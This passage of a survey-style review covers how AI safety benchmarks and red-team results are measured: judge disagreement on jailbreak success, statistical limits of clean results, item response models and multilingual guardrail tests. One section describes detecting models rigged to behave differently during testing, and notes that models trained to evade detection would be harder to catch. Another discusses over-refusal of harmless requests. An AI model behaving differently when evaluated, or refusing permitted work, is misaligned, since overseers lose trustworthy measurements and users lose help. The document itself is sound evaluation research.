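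Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested whether the judge could change which model looked safer. They used one attack on two models, with 520 requests each, and gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges. One of the researchers also labeled every response by hand, finding 48 successes. Four of the judges are shown here:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Successes missed | False alarms |
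|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |

The models were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels, and six of the eight judges scored them within one point of each other. But Llama 3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier and less safe under OpenAI Moderation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human had labeled as unsuccessful attacks, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

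After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap under OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant, so the choice of judge alone can produce a significant difference between two models. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because one person applied one definition of harm. Under that definition, for example, a fake news story counted only if it was plausible enough to cause harm, while instructions for making a weapon counted even if they wouldn't work.

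The success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. One of the judges rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only ratings of 5 gave 1.3%. A developer who switched to the stricter cutoff between versions would report a drop of more than two thirds even if the model hadn't changed.

Studies often leave the definition of success to the judge. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that apparent progress from one study to the next can depend on which judge each study used.

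The prompts can also be invalid. An earlier study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with OpenAI's usage policy. Only one would clearly lead to a violation if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Many asked whether the model *could* do something instead of asking it to.

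### What a clean result proves about rare failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that a red team finds no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this formula to work out what conclusions such a result can support. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
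|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |

No failures in 520 trials means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This is useful evidence about common failures, but it provides little evidence about rare, catastrophic ones or about whether a new version has improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each version. With 520 prompts for each version, the chance is 23%.

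These figures assume independent trials. Red teams often write prompts as variations on a few templates, which breaks local independence. If each template has ten variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur also points out that a red-team member who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

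Even when a developer publishes exact numbers, it can matter whether they count prompts or responses. Anthropic sampled five Claude 2 responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 prompts had produced harmful responses. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

A red team's failure to break a model is also weak evidence of safety if the team would have failed against an unsafe model too. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore doesn't make a test informative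 by itself. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but few developers report doing this.

### Which problems a difficulty model could repair

A difficulty model is best suited to correcting for unequal prompts, provided that the two sets share some prompts or the same panel of other models has been tested on both. Item response models fitted to safety prompts use the same approach. A red team that moves to harder prompts whenever a model resists is running an adaptive test, as Truong and colleagues do, but without such a link its prompts are not calibrated for difficulty as theirs are.

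Calibration is less helpful for comparing kinds of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a model may face much harder prompts on hate speech than on adult content. With results from a panel of models, a tester could say that one model is unusually weak on hate speech compared with the others. But those results can't show that hate speech is the greater risk in actual use, because that depends on what users ask.

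A statistical model can also correct for the number of attempts if the testers recorded it. If P is the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, then

log(−log(1 − P)) = log(−log(1 − p)) + log K.

On this scale, extra attempts shift every prompt by the same known amount, log K, which the analyst can subtract. The correction requires results for each prompt, because an overall rate doesn't show how much the prompts vary in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published logs are often not detailed enough for such corrections.

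Judge errors are harder to correct. If a judge misses successful attacks only on misinformation requests to one model, a check for differential item functioning might reveal the error. But if the judge is stricter about counting attacks as successful for every response from the new version, that version seems better at refusing all the prompts, which looks exactly like an improvement in safety. The remedy is to have one judge score saved responses from both versions and to compare its scores with human labels for each version separately.

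When failures are rare, a difficulty model can fill in missing data only with assumptions. If the tested model refuses every prompt, its ability has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Testers could instead use harder prompts, on which it sometimes fails, and extrapolate to ordinary ones. If it fails half the time on prompts seven logits harder than an ordinary request, the Rasch model, which sets discrimination to 1, predicts a failure rate of 0.09% on the ordinary request. With a discrimination of 0.8, the predicted rate is 0.37%, four times as high. Testers would need thousands of ordinary requests to find out which prediction is closer.

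## Item response models applied to safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the largest attempt so far to put safety prompts of unequal difficulty on one scale. For *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted 2PL models to six benchmarks, using 29 to 82 language models for each.

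### What ability means when the correct answer is a safe one

In both studies, a model passes an item if it gives the response the benchmark rewards, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. High ability then means the model refuses readily, and a difficult request is one that even strict models tend to comply with. Difficulty doesn't measure how much damage an answer could do. High ability doesn't show good judgment either, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

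Other benchmarks reward different behavior. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. On TruthfulQA, a model passes by answering truthfully. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, so Spagliardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as safe. If a model guessed at random among four options, 75% of its answers would count as safe on average. A new version that learned more biology would have a lower ability on this scale even if its developer had also made it better at refusing dangerous requests.

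Many models score close to 100% on the older benchmarks. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues see this range as extra resolution among the safest models. But ranking models by estimated ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by raw score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark, so most of the extra separation comes from the ability scale spreading out scores near 100%. With 1,000 prompts, one failure and four failures give scores of 99.9% and 99.6%, which are about 1.4 logits apart even though the difference could easily be chance.

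### Equal or unequal discrimination

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 2PL model because the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark. They also ran likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether a more flexible model improves the fit by more than chance would. The tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks.

The Rasch model did better on seven of the eight benchmarks under a different criterion, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to BIC's penalty for each extra parameter, since the 2PL model needs 200 to 1,300 more parameters per benchmark. The two findings are compatible, because prompts can differ in discrimination even if about 170 models are too few to estimate each prompt's discrimination well.

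A stability check supports that reading. The researchers split the models into two halves, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the same prompts' discrimination in the other. The prompts kept only 28% of their original discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values toward the middle raised these shares to 68% and 76%. Without these assumptions, a test-builder will tend to select prompts that seemed informative only by luck.

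### Three groups of benchmarks

To find out whether the benchmarks measure the same thing, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores, looking for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the observed correlations. One dimension explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

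| Factor | Benchmarks | What scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Phrase matching |

The 77% is a share of the variation in the eight benchmark abilities, although a web post about the work, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describes it as a share of the variation across all the items.

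The factor names are the researchers' interpretations, and some groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it is grouped with TruthfulQA instead of HarmBench. The groups also correspond to the kind of judge each benchmark uses. Different judges make different mistakes, so some of the correlation within a group may come from shared scoring errors. Scoring all the saved responses with one judge would help settle this.

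The number of factors is also uncertain. When the researchers fitted a model with several abilities directly to the individual prompts, two dimensions gave the best BIC, but predictions for held-out models kept improving noticeably up to three. They consider it firmly established only that there are at least two dimensions.

### A trade that an average can hide

Models that were better at refusing the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to be worse at answering the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If a developer's old version refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while the new version refuses 95% and answers 65%, both versions average 80%. But if the test suite has three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, the average rises from 80% to 87.5%, and the new version seems safer overall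 even though it has mainly become stricter.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so that all three scores rise with strictness. A 25-prompt test then reproduced the models' ranking on the full average with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 without the reversal. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a higher value is not necessarily better. A developer who wants to know whether a policy improved should look at OR-Bench-Hard separately from the other two scores.

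Models can refuse fewer harmless requests without complying with more harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones in 21 models. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide (about −0.46 to 0.41), but it still excludes a correlation as strong as the one in the larger study. The correlation therefore seems to depend on the choice of models and prompts. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones, so a developer could have improved it on both counts.

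Even refusal of harmful requests may not be a single ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. Scores on three of the four relevant datasets were too close to the maximum to be useful, and results on the fourth, HarmBench, needed more than one dimension to fit. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a single ability to HarmBench results from the same collection. Their scale can still rank models that differ widely, but a small gain on it could mean that a model had improved on only one kind of harm.

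### How short a safety test can be

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each of the three factors, 75 prompts in total. They selected the prompts using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest.

| Factor | Error compared with 25 random prompts | Rank correlation, selected prompts | Rank correlation, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 24% lower | 0.94 | 0.90 |
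| Truthfulness | 15% lower | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 3% lower | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The selected prompts helped most with truthfulness rankings and hardly at all with contextual harm. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, adaptive tests of ten prompts had errors 18% to 34% lower than tests of ten random prompts. With 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

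Spagliardi and colleagues used Fluid Benchmarking's adaptive procedure to look for the smallest test that would rank ten held-out models with an average correlation of at least 0.90.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
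| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive test did not reach it with 3,000. Unreliable discrimination estimates are a likely cause, because only 19 models were left to calibrate more than 11,000 questions. On HarmBench, selection helped in one study but not in the other, though the two studies used different models and measured success differently.

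Six prompts are enough to rank very different models roughly correctly on AIR-Bench, but not to show whether a small update made a model safer, because six yes-or-no answers leave a wide margin of error. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that difficulty and discrimination describe a prompt only in relation to the models tested. This matters especially for safety, because developers choose what their models should refuse. If a company changes its policy on medical advice, medical prompts can become easier or harder for its next model while the difficulty of other prompts stays the same.

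### What a pattern of answers reveals

An item response model predicts both how many prompts a model should pass and which ones. Suppose a model has chances of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of passing four prompts. It should pass two on average. It has a 40% chance of passing only the two easiest and a 0.09% chance of passing only the two hardest. Both results give a score of 50%, but the second is about 440 times less likely.

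*Person-fit* statistics measure how surprising a record is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used

l_z = (log-likelihood of the record − its expected value) / its standard deviation,

calculated at the model's estimated ability. A very negative value means that the model failed prompts it should have passed and passed prompts it should have failed.

Researchers tested the statistic on HarmBench, using models deliberately set up to behave differently during the test. They set the cutoff to flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic flagged 57 of 61 runs when the change affected only part of the test, but only 11 of 31 when it affected every prompt, because a model that changes uniformly looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) encountered the same ambiguity in 1986.

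The researchers re-estimated each model's ability from 40 prompts and compared it with the model's usual value in earlier results. This comparison caught 84% of the uniform changes, which had raised apparent safety by a median of 1.69 logits. Combining it with another check caught 94% to 97% of all altered runs.

These results are promising, but a 10% false-alarm rate is high if few models behave differently under test. If 20 of 1,000 models did so and person-fit caught 18 of them, it would also flag 98 of the other 980. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also expect models trained to evade detection to be harder to catch than their test cases. A shift in ability isn't enough by itself to identify its cause. A developer who has just retrained a model for safety hopes to see the same rise, so the check can show that behavior changed but not whether the change will last outside the test.

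Models with the same ability can behave differently. A 40-prompt test separated all but 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Within those 41 pairs, the two models' answers were scored differently on a median of 1,052 prompts. An update that leaves every ability estimate unchanged may therefore have fixed hundreds of failures and introduced hundreds of others, and a developer can see this only by comparing the answers prompt by prompt.

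### Safety in ten languages

Translation changes a prompt's difficulty in ways that an average can't separate from a model's safety. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 16 commercial models on 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They ran most models with several settings for randomness, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten responses to every prompt, or 1.9 million in all. Their model of a safe response is

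log-odds of a safe response = a × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)].

- θ is the model's general safety, and β is the request's difficulty in English.
- γ is the effect of the language on all requests and all models.
- δ is how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than its general safety would suggest.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language, which is DIF between languages.

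In English, γ, δ and τ are all zero. Suppose a = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, so the model responds safely to a request in English 88% of the time. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.5 and τ is 1 in Swahili, the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.2 and the rate falls to 55%. More than half of the drop in log-odds comes from this particular request, so the drop is weak evidence about the model's safety in Swahili generally.

The data can't separate these effects without further assumptions. If we add 0.5 to γ for Swahili and subtract 0.5 from τ for every Swahili prompt, all the predictions stay the same. The same is true if we add 0.5 to both γ and every model's δ. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that most values of τ are close to zero, and they use anchor prompts whose difficulty seems to survive translation. They select the anchors in two steps:

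1. They keep requests that get safe responses between 5% and 95% of the time.
2. For each remaining request, they measure how much its fitted difficulty and discrimination differ between English and each other language. They average this over the languages and keep the 40 requests with the smallest differences.

The fit then keeps τ very close to zero for these 40, but not exactly zero. A standard method, which repeatedly discards suspicious anchors, had left none because almost every request changed in at least one of the ten languages.

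To test the selection, they simulated data in which they knew which prompts had changed in translation. The table shows the percentage of the 40 selected anchors that had changed. Random selection would give about the percentage in the first column.

| Prompts changed by translation | Half easier, half harder | All harder | Mix estimated from the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
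| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

The method works well when some prompts become harder and others become easier. When half the prompts become harder, it does worse than random selection, because the shared shift looks like a language effect and the unchanged prompts look like exceptions. The last column is less independent than it seems, because the researchers drew the simulated changes from estimates that already relied on their anchors. They present it as a consistency check.

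### Findings of the language study

Previous work suggested that models would be least safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. This held for many GPT configurations, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A check found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, and correcting for it changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so failure to understand the prompts doesn't explain the difference.

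Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 configurations are not independent cases. Of the 16 models, each counted once, 6 were least safe in English. A second set of prompts, XSafety, gave a similar share (22 of 53 configurations), but that group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The pattern is therefore real for some models, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

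Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", still produced some of the most extreme values. Large values were more common for requests about physical crimes such as theft than for those about discrimination. These findings are more reliable for broad categories than for single prompts, because the ranking of prompts depended partly on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with other reference languages, two lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ shared about 55 prompts on average, far more than chance would produce.

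A single safety ability explained the dataset fairly well, which seems to contradict the larger study's finding of several factors. But almost all the requests in the dataset were ones a model should refuse, so it could not have revealed a tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A language model did rate 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, though, including one about protecting a credit card from criminals, and models that helped with those may have been scored as unsafe.

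The full model predicted responses well in a language left out of the fit, with an AUC of 0.875, while averages based on language did no better than guessing. For a family of models left out of the fit, the full model did slightly worse than the other models' average on the same prompt in the same language (0.834 against 0.863). The decomposition is therefore more useful for finding where a known model fails than for predicting how a new one will behave.

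### Extending a scale that has become too short

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which adds prompts when a model falls outside the range that the existing ones can measure. They built separate Rasch scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to abandon a correct answer. The method works as follows:

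1. Nine reference models answer 500 candidate prompts for each scale, up to 40 times each.
2. The program keeps a prompt if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. This leaves 183 to 416 anchor prompts per scale, and a Rasch fit gives their difficulties.
3. A new model takes an adaptive test on the anchors, whose difficulties stay fixed.
4. If its ability lies outside the reference models' range, the program searches for about 50 new prompts that the model passes roughly half the time.
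5. The reference models answer the new prompts too. This puts their difficulties on the old scale, and the program estimates the new model's ability again.

Wang and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that the reference models cover the range of abilities to be measured, and steps 4 and 5 are meant to help when they don't. The second is that the discarded prompts carried too little information to matter, which the researchers checked by comparing 15 filtering rules. The method also relies on the Rasch model, which doesn't fit exactly. When the researchers left out one reference model at a time, prompt difficulties typically changed by about 0.1 logits, around three times as much as sampling error would produce. The left-out model's ability changed by at most 0.08.

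That assumption matters more for the new prompts. Falcon-H1R-7B refused harmful requests so often that its ability was about 3.3, while the reference models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. On a prompt that Falcon passes half the time, the Rasch model predicts that the strictest reference model would pass about 4 times in 40 and the least strict less than once. The difficulty estimates for the new prompts therefore depend on a few passes and on the exact shape of the curve far from its center.

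| Model and scale | Adaptive test | All anchors | All anchors plus new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, refusing harmful requests | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisting pressure | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.96 |

The standard errors in the last column are 0.02 to 0.03, but they understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the prompt difficulties were known. In the third row, the adaptive estimate was 1.78, below the top of the reference range on that scale, which was 2.18. A rule that used only this estimate would not have started the search, even though the full anchor set put the model well outside the range.

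The shared anchors may be enough to compare two versions of a model. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a reasoning version of phi-4, and both answered the same anchor prompts. The reasoning version was 1.2 logits better at following instructions and 1.8 logits better at resisting pressure. But it was 0.4 logits worse at refusing harmful requests and 0.9 logits worse at answering harmless ones, so both kinds of refusal error increased.
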